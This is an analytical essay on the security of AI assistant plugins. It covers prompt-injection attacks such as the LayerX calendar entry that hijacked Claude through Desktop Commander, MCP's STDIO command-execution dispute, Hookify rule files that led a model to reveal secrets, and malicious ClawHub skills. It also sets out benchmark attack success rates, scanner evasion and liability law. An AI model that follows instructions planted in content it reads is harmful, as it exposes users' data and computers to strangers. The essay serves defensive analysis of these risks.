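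In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes the same fault in terms of what an attacker needs. An assistant is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. A stranger can then use text to instruct the assistant to find private data and send it out. If any of the three is missing, this theft cannot happen.

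One plugin can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, open the user's private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed their contents. More often, the three come from different plugins, and Willison's main complaint about MCP is that it encourages people to mix tools from different sources.

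The trifecta covers only theft, so it is narrower than the count of paths. An attacker can delete files with just untrusted content and a tool that can delete them. A tool that runs commands is especially dangerous because it can usually also read files from the disk and send them over the network, which gives the attacker the other two parts of the trifecta. This is why LayerX needed only a calendar and Desktop Commander.

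Vendors have usually dealt with such thefts by blocking the channel through which the data leaves. In July 2026, for example, a researcher showed that Claude could leak a user's name, home city and employer by following a series of links on a hostile website, each standing for one letter. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links found on pages it had fetched. Willison lists more than a dozen products with similar problems, and vendors promptly fixed almost all of them.

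Willison overstated the case in 2025 when he argued that vendors can do nothing once users combine tools themselves. In June 2026 he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests an attacker could use to send data out of ChatGPT, because those limits do not rely on a model's judgement. But a vendor can restrict only the connections it controls, so an attacker could still send data out through a local server with its own network access.

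### How often injections succeed

A path leads to harm only if an attacker gets text into something the assistant reads, the model follows it, the host allows the resulting action, and that action is worth the attacker's trouble. Going from 12 paths to 20 does not make an attack two-thirds more likely. The extra reader gives attackers one more place to plant text, and the extra actor adds to what they can do if the attack succeeds. LayerX and Koi both demonstrated their attacks themselves, and neither reported a victim.

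The step that has changed most in 2026 is the model following an attacker's instructions. Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in attacking AI models, has turned some of the best entries into a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks. The attacks are designed to make an assistant steal or destroy data, take over a system or move money. The usual measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

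Anthropic and OpenAI published the figures below in September 2026, OpenAI's in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. Adaptive attackers are automated programs that learn from earlier attempts.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, without injection probes | 0.1% after 1 attempt, 1.0% after 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, with OpenAI's safeguards | 8.5% after 15 attempts |
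| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark | 9.2% after 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 27.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Strongest adaptive attacker, coding tasks | 56.87% of attempts, or 12.80% with probes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Adaptive attacker, screen control | 0.07% of attempts, with or without probes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser tasks, attacks first developed against an older model | 2.64% of attempts, or 0% with Anthropic's strongest safeguards |

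These are the best models of the time. Injection attacks on most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 attempts. The same set of plugins can therefore be much riskier with one model than with another. MCP lets people move plugins between assistants, and some assistants, such as OpenClaw, let the user choose the model. A plugin's developer cannot state the risk of injection accurately without knowing which model will read the plugin's results.

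The benchmark's most encouraging result for plugins comes from the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest to an assistant with connectors. Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 0.0% for Fable 5.1 in these scenarios, even after 15 attempts. Most of the successful attacks came when the model was controlling a screen.

The worst result was the 56.87% attack success rate in coding. Gray Swan trained this attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this a stress test because real attackers rarely know the exact setup and risk detection with every failure. Every successful attack came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety filter suspects a request involves hacking. It handled about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826, and none of those attacks succeeded.

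That is reassuring about the newer model, although the filter may have diverted the most aggressive attacks. The product is less reassuring, because a safeguard meant for a different danger often left the attacker facing Opus 4.8 when the user had chosen Fable 5.1. Even with probes, at least one attempt succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

Progress has still been fast. Four days before LayerX's report, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat summarised. When that model controlled a screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time. In September's screen-control test, only 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. The tests may differ in difficulty, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the September figures no longer describe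 its newest model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the new model's system card.

The February results also show that an attack success rate from one setting can be a poor guide to another. In the coding test, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks. That same week, LayerX wrote that its plainly worded calendar entry triggered the attack "reliably". LayerX did not give a success rate or name the model, which may have been an older one.

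The user's request may also explain part of the difference. Benchmark attacks usually try to pull the model away from its task, which makes them easier to detect. In LayerX's case, the user had asked Claude to take care of whatever was in the calendar, so following the entry could look like part of the task. Willison raises a similar problem with coding assistants. A software package's instructions might tell the assistant to run a helper program before testing, as many legitimate packages do, and the helper could be malicious. Better resistance to suspicious commands gives little protection against attacks like these, because the commands look routine.

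Tests of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks actions before they run, have produced conflicting results. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded (72 scenarios, each run ten times). Even if the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger then published an attack that worked in three of five runs, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Five runs are too few to estimate a general success rate, but they show that some attacks can succeed.

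Willison responds to low attack success rates by saying that in security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the 1% that works. Whether this is fair depends on how easily they can repeat an attempt. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, as in Fable 5.1's benchmark result, the attacker could expect about one success per thousand assistants that read the message. The risk to any one user is small, but the attack may still be worthwhile because sending another thousand emails costs almost nothing.

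The real rate could be much lower, since the benchmark consists of attacks that had already worked on several models, and mail filters would stop some messages. It could also be higher for someone worth a tailored attack, such as a company's system administrator. The success rate measures only how often attacks succeed. The damage depends on the tools the model can use, and even one success in a thousand attempts can give an attacker control of the whole computer.

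### How much of the design a vendor could change

The specialists who spoke to CSO Online disagreed about whether Anthropic could have avoided the problem. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, said that chaining actions is the purpose of an agent and cannot be fixed. He wanted Anthropic to improve its permission boundaries and companies to control which extensions they deploy. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, blamed the lack of a common standard for what AI tools may do, which forces each vendor to invent its own system of permissions.

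Rock Lambros, of the security firm RockCyber, thought that defence had already failed. Anthropic had built a sandbox for Claude Code and then released desktop extensions without one. Paz also considered the fault specific to Claude Desktop. He said he had compared it with Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and that those products asked permission before going beyond the user's explicit instructions. This comparison is weaker if, as Anthropic says, the attack on Claude worked only when the user had turned off permission prompts. Paz did not say whether he had changed similar settings in the other products.

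LayerX's stronger point is that most competing products run inside a browser, where a hijacked assistant cannot directly open the user's files or run programs. These products are still vulnerable to injection. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* recounts that in January 2026 the security firm Miggo described how calendar invitations could make Google's Gemini leak private data. That attack began in much the same way as LayerX's, but the reported harm was a leak rather than control of the computer.

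Ben Alta and Lambros are each right about a different part of the design. No vendor can yet promise a model that always ignores strangers' instructions, and OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Unrestricted access to the computer, however, is a design choice. If Desktop Commander had run in a sandbox containing only one project folder, the same calendar entry could still have fooled Claude, but the attacker's code could not have read the rest of the user's disk.

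## The case that informed users may grant full access

Vendors and many experienced users defend unrestricted access to the computer as a design choice. In their view, a plugin is software that someone has decided to install, and broad access makes it worth installing. A coding assistant that cannot run commands cannot test the code it writes. If it can see only one project folder, it may never find a faulty setting elsewhere on the disk that makes a program crash.

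Informed users know roughly what could go wrong, and some, including OpenClaw users, set their own limits. If a vendor took the access away, many of them could write a short script that gave the model the same access with no approval prompts. On this view, the vendor should say clearly what a plugin can do and then respect an adult's decision, just as operating systems let the owner of a computer delete nearly everything on it.

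According to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, MCP's maintainers want the protocol to remain an "unopinionated" standard, so they place few limits on what developers can run. A bank and a hobbyist need different rules, but a rule in the protocol would apply to both.

The consent argument works only if the user's decision covers the harm that later occurs. A user who lets an assistant run commands has not necessarily agreed to let it run a stranger's commands, as happened in the calendar attack. Users also cannot accept risks on behalf of other people, yet a mailbox contains other people's messages, and a programmer's keys may give access to an employer's systems.

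### The command that starts a server

In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described a weakness in how MCP starts local servers. The host reads a command from a configuration entry, passes it to the operating system, and then exchanges text with the new program through a channel called STDIO (standard input/output). Nothing checks beforehand that the command will start an MCP server. If it starts something else, the host receives an error, but the command has already run (The Hacker News, 2026).

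Anyone who can write that entry can therefore run any program with the host's permissions. This behaviour is part of Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries that implement the protocol for developers, so products built on them tend to share it.

OX Security ran commands on six live services with paying customers, and its reports to developers led to at least ten entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. Its estimates of scale are weaker. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains that the company extrapolated its figure of 200,000 from about 7,000 servers it found at public addresses. Its figure of 150 million downloads includes repeat installations, and a copy on a private laptop may never take its configuration from a stranger.

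Anthropic declined to change the protocol. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes Anthropic's reply that "this design does represent a secure default", although VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's only word on record is "expected". Nine days after first hearing from the researchers in January, Anthropic updated its security guidance to advise caution with STDIO. LangChain, which maintains a library for connecting AI applications to MCP servers, replied that each application's author must check input from untrusted sources.

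VentureBeat gives the fullest account of the maintainers' reasoning, which is that anyone who can edit a computer's MCP configuration already has the authority to run commands there and could type the same ones into a terminal. A strict filter on commands would stop MCP from starting local programs, which is the purpose of STDIO, and a loose one would let an attacker do the same harm through a permitted program.

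This is right when the user writes the entry. In the cases the researchers reported, someone else did.

| How the command gets into the configuration | Example | Did the computer's owner choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user enters it | Ordinary use of a local server | Yes |
| A visitor to a web application fills in its server form | LangFlow | No |
| A visitor alters a web request to reach an option missing from the form | Letta AI, DocsGPT | No |
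| The assistant proposes it after reading a hostile page, and the user clicks to accept | Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot | Only if they understood what the click would do |
| The assistant adds it after reading a hostile page, without asking | Windsurf | No |

LangFlow is an IBM-owned, open-source tool for building AI applications. bdtechtalks reports that researchers found more than 915 copies open to the internet, where anyone could request a session token and submit a launch command without logging in. MCP's maintainers can fairly say that they didn't leave out the login or put those copies online, but OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists similar mistakes in products from many separate teams. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that a failure "stops being a developer mistake" when so many independent products share it.

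Windsurf, a coding assistant, is a harder case for the maintainers. A hostile web page could lead its model to add a server to the configuration, and Windsurf then started the server without asking. The user had authorised the assistant to edit the file, but a stranger had chosen the command that started the server. Other coding assistants require at least one click, so their vendors do not consider the attack a vulnerability, according to OX Security. But the click is weak evidence of consent if the user sees only a change to a settings file and does not realise that accepting it will start a program.

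### Fixes that leave the choice with developers

According to CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026), the researchers proposed, among other things, that the SDKs block high-risk programs by default, including the shells that run typed commands. Their own results count against this proposal. Flowise and Upsonic, two other tools for building AI applications, already allowed only certain programs. The researchers got past both lists because one of the permitted programs could itself run any command, which fits the maintainers' argument. The same result also weakens LangChain's position, because Flowise's and Upsonic's developers had tried to check their input and failed.

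Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads the research team, made a better proposal to bdtechtalks. The SDKs would block arbitrary commands unless a developer set a flag whose name made the danger plain. Developers who needed the feature could still use it, and the flag would have warned LangFlow's developers about what their web form exposed. It would help much less with Windsurf or Claude Code. Their users can add any local server, so the vendors would probably leave the flag on all the time.

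MCP also sets more policy for products than the "unopinionated" argument implies. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), which is now final, requires hosts that offer one-click installation to show the complete command, warn that running it may be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve. Delimarsky accepts that some users will approve malicious commands anyway and recommends additional protection such as sandboxes.

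The maintainers therefore require a consent dialog but only recommend the technical limit. The dialog helps most when a command is obviously wrong. A more typical command names a package to download and start, and a user who reads it all still won't know what the package does.

### The trusted folder

Pluto Security had a similar dispute with Anthropic over Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace for Claude Code. Hookify reads rules from files in the project folder and passes them to the model through a channel meant for trusted system messages. Programmers often open projects that other people wrote. If such a project contains a rule file, Hookify loads it, and whoever wrote the file can instruct the model.

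The researchers tried five malicious instructions on Claude Opus 4.6, each worded as a harmless project convention. The model followed all five without flagging any. It revealed environment variables and read a file of secrets that was supposed to stay on the computer. The test shows that this method can work, but five attempts on an older model cannot establish a success rate, and an attacker would still need a way to get the secrets off the computer.

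Anthropic closed the report, saying the behavior was as designed. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder, and Anthropic called this dialog the security boundary. It said that once the user accepts, the project's configuration, including Hookify's rules, "is intentionally loaded".

This answer is stronger than Pluto Security acknowledges. The same configuration can include hooks, so someone who controls a trusted folder can run a program directly and has little need to influence the model through Hookify. Changing Hookify alone would not protect a user who trusts a hostile project.

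Anthropic has also fixed flaws that let attackers get around the dialog. In one, fixed in 2026, a project's settings could redirect Claude Code's network traffic and expose the user's API key, which gives access to a paid account, before the user had answered the dialog. Claude Code now makes no network requests until the user accepts.

The dialog still relies heavily on one click. Someone might trust a folder only to read the code or to have Claude check whether it is safe. Check Point Research notes that any contributor who can commit to a project can edit its Claude Code settings file. Trusting the folder therefore means trusting all those contributors, and perhaps others who join later.

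Plugins add to the risks the user accepts. Pluto Security reports that a skill can list tools that Claude may use without asking. The skill's author can therefore remove approval prompts the user expected.

Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, lets users open an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode, where they can read the code but many features that might run it are disabled.

### What each side means by a boundary

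Anthropic and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers hold that someone who edits the configuration or accepts the dialog has authorized a program or project. They consider an attack a vulnerability only if it succeeds without that authorization. MCP's security policy, for example, classifies a sandbox escape as a vulnerability, but not an attack by a local server on the host that started it.

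OX Security and Pluto Security want a barrier that still works after the user makes a mistake, such as a sandbox or a host that can start only the servers on a fixed list, whatever text it receives from outside. Pluto Security objects that with Hookify, Anthropic leaves the user as the "structural defense".

The maintainers use "boundary" in its usual computer-security sense, and every system has to give someone the final say. But identifying who gave permission does not reduce the damage if that person was wrong. Accepting the dialog lets a malicious project in, yet an ordinary user who hears the dialog called "the security boundary" could easily think it will contain the project.

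### How far a plugin resembles ordinary software

ARMO, another security firm, argues that MCP's way of starting servers is no more dangerous than "npm install", the command JavaScript programmers use to add other people's code to a project. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports the argument and calls it "technically substantive and practically irrelevant".

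The comparison with npm packages is relevant to dishonest plugins. A malicious local server, like a malicious npm package, can run with the user's rights and read their files. Pluto Security also accepts the comparison, and advises people to review a local plugin as strictly as they would an npm package.

In practice, the requirement that users be informed may not be very strict. Kapner writes that most developers install Claude Code plugins without reading any of the source code, but gives no figures. They rely mainly on the plugin author's reputation, as people do with most software.

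The comparison fails for honest plugins. A text editor's developers decide what it does, and an outsider usually needs a bug to control it. With an assistant, an outsider can misuse a plugin that has no bugs by sending text to the model, as in LayerX's calendar attack. The user judged the plugin's developer at installation, but the danger comes from anyone who can later write something the assistant reads, and the plugin's source code would not have revealed who those people were.

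Microsoft Office has faced a version of this problem. Its documents can contain macros, small programs that attackers used for years to infect computers. Office showed a warning with a button to enable the macros, and many people clicked it. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros in files from the internet by default. People who need a macro can still unblock it, but no longer with one click on the warning.

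Microsoft therefore kept the feature for people who wanted it without relying on a warning to protect everyone else. Vendors who compare plugins with ordinary software could do the same.

### Whether a warning shifts responsibility

American product liability law has addressed this question for physical products. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) summarises the rules and recommends how courts should apply them. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its absence makes the product not reasonably safe. According to the official commentary, warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design".

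The commentary describes a worker who loses his balance on a garbage truck and catches his foot in the compacting machinery. Large red letters on the truck told workers to keep their hands and feet away, but he can still argue that the truck needed a guard, because a warning cannot stop someone from slipping. The developer who watches Claude but cannot stop it before a secret key leaks is in much the same position.

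An older rule, in the 1965 *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, was more favorable to sellers. A seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. Neither version is binding by itself, and states differ in how much of each they have adopted.

Under the newer rule, much depends on whether a safer design would be reasonable. The injured person normally has to show that one was feasible, and the court can consider how much usefulness the safer design would lose and the range of products available to consumers. Nobody can yet build a model that never follows a stranger's instructions, so a good warning may be enough for that weakness. A warning is a weaker defense if the complaint is that an extension had access to the whole disk. Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, which suggests that a similar limit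 for desktop extensions was at least feasible.

The user's choices still matter, because courts can reduce compensation for a careless user. A person who read a clear warning and then turned off the approval prompts would probably receive less than one whose assistant came with the prompts already off.

### The European rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the injured person does not have to prove the manufacturer was negligent.

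The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies also cannot use their terms of service to exclude liability under the directive.

Several provisions apply well to plugin attacks. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to connect, so a vendor could not defend an assistant by discussing each plugin separately. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect, although the user's own fault can reduce or remove it.

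Vendors also have some protection under the recitals, under which a manufacturer does not consent to a connection with another company's component merely by making the connection possible. A vendor could use this argument for a third-party extension, but it would be much less convincing for Hookify, which Pluto Security describes as published by Anthropic.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage. If a hijacked assistant destroys a family's photographs, the family can claim for the loss, though probably for little or nothing if they have a backup. A freelance designer who loses client files cannot claim, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. It also does not compensate people for a privacy breach or a purely financial loss alone. Many published attacks on assistants steal secrets from people at work, and those victims would usually have to rely on other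 laws, such as contract or data protection law.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers what manufacturers must do before they sell a product. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then, products must have secure default settings, limit openings for attackers and contain no known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows these requirements apply.

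Manufacturers must also tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks. This duty is in addition to their others, so a warning does not excuse an insecure default.

Informed users could still choose broad access under this law. It regulates a product's default settings, so a manufacturer can offer a setting that permits more. For example, an extension might start with access to one folder and no network connection, and let the user grant more. The main exception to the secure default is for tailor-made products, where the manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration.

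Breaking this rule could also make a manufacturer easier to sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage that occurred, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

### Free and open-source software

Both EU laws exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a skill and earns nothing from it would normally be exempt. But free software can still be commercial if a company uses it to make money from another service, so a vendor that gives away plugins for its paid assistant might have to comply.

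The exemption gives MCP's maintainers part of what they argued for in the STDIO dispute. Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The foundation is probably an "open-source software steward" under the Cyber Resilience Act, meaning an organisation that provides lasting support for free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they have fewer duties than manufacturers and cannot be fined under the act.

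A company that builds free libraries into a commercial product must vet them carefully and is responsible for the finished product. This places the main burden on application developers, as LangChain wanted. But Anthropic is an application developer too. Although it could say that a foundation is now responsible for the MCP libraries, Claude Desktop and Claude Code are its own products.

Someone who uses a volunteer's assistant with a hobbyist's plugin may have nobody to claim compensation from under the directive. The consent argument is easiest to accept in this case, because neither developer sold anything or promised much, but the user also has the least protection if granting full access causes harm.

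### What courts have not decided

No court appears to have ruled on whether broad plugin access is a design defect. One of the closest American decisions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over the death of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. This was a preliminary ruling, and other courts may disagree.

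A claim over a stolen password would face another difficulty in the United States, where product liability mainly covers injury and damage to other property. Courts would have to decide whether copying someone's data counts as either of these or only as a financial loss.

In Europe, it is unclear whether a skill that contains only written instructions counts as software. The directive covers programs but not mere information. A person can read the skill like a document, but the assistant acts on it much as a computer acts on a program.

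It is also unclear how the Cyber Resilience Act will apply to prompt injection. The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so manufacturers would have a poor defence if they argued only that the assistant was working as designed. But a regulator that required them to eliminate prompt injection would have to keep off the market almost every assistant that reads email. It would be more realistic to require manufacturers to limit what a hijacked assistant can reach.

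## The case for leaving the checking to the marketplace

Most people cannot judge a plugin's code, and many of those who can never look at it. A third view is therefore that the marketplaces where people find plugins should do the checking. A marketplace would review and scan each plugin before listing it, sign it so that later changes can be detected, and remove it if it turned out to be harmful. Phone app stores already work roughly this way, and hardly anyone expects phone owners to inspect an app's code.

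Microsoft's store for Visual Studio Code extensions is a closer model because those extensions can run programs on a developer's computer. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Microsoft scans and signs every extension and uninstalls blocked ones from users' machines.

A marketplace can also notice patterns that no single user could. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes 314 malicious skills that one account had published on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. Each posed as an ordinary tool, such as a finance tracker. A user considering one would have seen a plausible description, but ClawHub could have seen hundreds of similar uploads from the same publisher.

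Other users' opinions are a poor substitute for a store's checks. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that 78% of the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June had no stars or comments. Of the skills whose text they could read, 58% contained signs of shell commands.

The comparison with phones leaves out sandboxing. A phone isolates each app, so an app that slips past review still can't freely read other apps' data. A malicious skill that slips past ClawHub's review often runs with all the user's permissions, which makes the store's mistakes more harmful.

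### How the checks work

According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), ClawHub's own system combines the results of three scanners with information about the publisher and issues a single verdict. At the time of the study, in June, digital signing was only a proposal.

ClawHub's audit mainly checks whether a skill's name, description and requested access match its contents, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. Powerful access does not count against a skill if the publisher discloses it and the skill needs it.

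| Check | What it examines | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Users' experience after installation | Obvious misbehaviour | Theft that nobody notices |
| Antivirus engines | Files and web addresses | Known malware | New malware, and harmful instructions in ordinary language |
| Fixed rules | Patterns in text and code | Disguised code, suspicious commands | Anything the rules do not cover |
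| Review by a language model | The skill's instructions and scripts together | Harmful steps described in prose | Attacks with a convincing explanation |
| Test run | Behaviour on an isolated computer | Theft of planted passwords, unexpected connections | Harm that starts after the test |
| Human review | Purpose, code and publisher | Access that makes no sense for the task | Whatever the reviewer has no time to read |
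| Signature or pinned version | Whether the files are the approved ones | Later tampering | Harm already present at approval |

A skill called "Yahoo Finance", which VirusTotal examined, shows why a store needs more than antivirus software. None of the antivirus engines flagged the package, because it contained almost no code. Its instructions told users to download and run a program from elsewhere, which several engines did identify as malicious. A language model that analysed the instructions flagged the danger.

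Human review is harder to provide at this scale. Xiong and Zhang found that 26,229 of the skills on ClawHub in June were created in March, or about 850 a day. At ten minutes per skill, reviewing them as they arrived would have taken about 18 people working eight hours every day, not counting updates.

### ClawHub in early 2026

At first ClawHub did very little checking. The Hacker News reported that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill.

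In February, Koi's *ClawHavoc* described an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. The audit found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from a single campaign. Koi sells software for checking plugins and used the report to introduce a free scanner, but VirusTotal independently found the same malware on the store.

The skills in the main campaign looked professional, but each had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack relied on users, or their assistants, following these instructions. It needed no prompt injection and no flaw in OpenClaw.

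By 16 February, Koi had raised its count to 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 listed. It gave no figures for infected computers or stolen money.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, first let users report skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill with more than three separate reports. This could limit a campaign after several people had recognised it, but someone whose password had been stolen might never connect the theft with a skill. ClawHub then began sending every new skill to VirusTotal and showing the result on the skill's page.

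Attackers adapted within days. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* identified 40 skills from two accounts that sent users to a convincing website for an OpenClaw tool they supposedly needed. The malware was on the website, so scans of the skill files found nothing. The hosting company, Vercel, took the site down by 9 February, which stopped that version of the attack for all 40 skills.

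ClawHub's public backup on GitHub still contained malicious skills that the store had deleted, and people who copied the backup received them too.

### Why the counts differ

Koi's first figure is 12% of ClawHub. *ClawdPwned* examined 2,556 skills there at around the same time and identified 49 (about 2%) as likely malicious. The security firm Snyk, which also sells a scanner, confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand in its *Technical Report* (2026). Snyk did not have time to review everything its detectors had flagged, so its figure is a minimum.

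In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two other registries. They searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran the candidates in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys, and saw suspicious behavior in 762 cases. After reviewing those cases by hand, they confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills searched.

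Two larger collections had similarly low shares of malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills among about 150,000 in seven registries, 262 of them in three registries that already had security checks. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 82 skills that concealed a harmful purpose, among 134,934.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious skills | How the researchers identified them |
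|---|---|---|---|
| Koi (sells scanning) | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | Audit with an OpenClaw assistant; a researcher checked every finding |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | 49 "likely" | Assessment against a standard list of AI risks |
| *Technical Report* (Snyk sells scanning) | An archive of ClawHub | At least 76 | Scan, then review of some flagged skills |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two registries | 157 | Pattern search, test run and manual review |
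| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven registries | 400 | Scan, then review of all 620 flagged skills |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 in three marketplaces | 82 | Scan, then review of a sample of flagged skills |

Part of the difference comes from duplicates, since one publisher can upload the same attack under dozens of names, and a study may count each upload or count the attack once. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills and concluded that they came largely from a few campaigns. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from that collection in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, and 193 skills remained.

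Researchers also disagree about what is malicious. Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills that Liu's team had confirmed as malicious, and agreed about only 95. They considered 34 harmless and the rest risky or suspicious, without clear evidence of bad intent. Liu's team took the registries' removal of all 157 as support for its findings. But the maintainers may have just trusted the report.

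Surveys also miss malicious skills that stores have already removed, as *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) points out. Percentages are even less reliable than counts when the size of the store changes quickly. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's estimate that more than 800 malicious skills made up about 20% of ClawHub, while Koi's count of 824 comes to less than 8%.

Most of these figures support the view that malicious skills are a small minority outside a few large campaigns. They don't measure how likely a user is to install one, since a malicious skill with a popular name could be downloaded more often than many harmless skills.

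### How accurate the scanners are

Scanners flag far more skills than researchers confirm as malicious. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that the scanners on two marketplaces flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

The researchers then looked at the GitHub projects around 2,887 flagged cases. A command that looks alarming by itself can make sense in a project for managing servers. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This is good evidence of false alarms, but it leaves out ClawHub, whose skills lacked surrounding projects. An attacker could also build a respectable-looking project to hide a malicious skill.

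Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on skills already labeled malicious or harmless. Stores use four of them, and the best of those, Cisco's skill-scanner, missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. In a store with 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, it would catch about 95 malicious skills and flag about 1,760 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 20 would be correct.

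Another detector, skill-vetter, balanced the two kinds of error better, missing 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagging 6.3% of safe ones. In the same imaginary store, about one of its warnings in eight would be right. Many of the test skills were artificial, so the error rates could be different on a real marketplace. They also depend on which language model the scanner uses. On one set of real skills, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scored 0.79 out of 1 with one model and 0.16 with another, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

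Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The store's three scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention. These included skills with privacy or financial risks, so the figures do not mean the scanners missed that much malware. But a clean result was weak reassurance, since about a quarter of the skills that no scanner flagged also needed attention.

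Attackers can test a harmful skill against a scanner before they publish it. The security consultancy Trail of Bits got harmful skills past ClawHub's scanners, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on the marketplace skills.sh. Its *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that three of the four test skills took less than an hour to design and build.

The same researchers also found that a legitimate skill can look dangerous. Anthropic's skills for Microsoft Office files contain a script that loads extra compiled code into another program, apparently to get around a restriction in Claude's sandbox. A scanner that blocked every such technique would block these skills, but one that relied on the explanation in the file could let through malicious code with a false explanation. Trail of Bits therefore recommends that organisations choose plugins from small, curated collections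 and control who can update them.

### When a plugin changes after review

A check at publication can only examine what exists at that time. The security firm AIR, which sells a curated marketplace, demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill for designing web pages. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the test from the firm's report and GitHub records.

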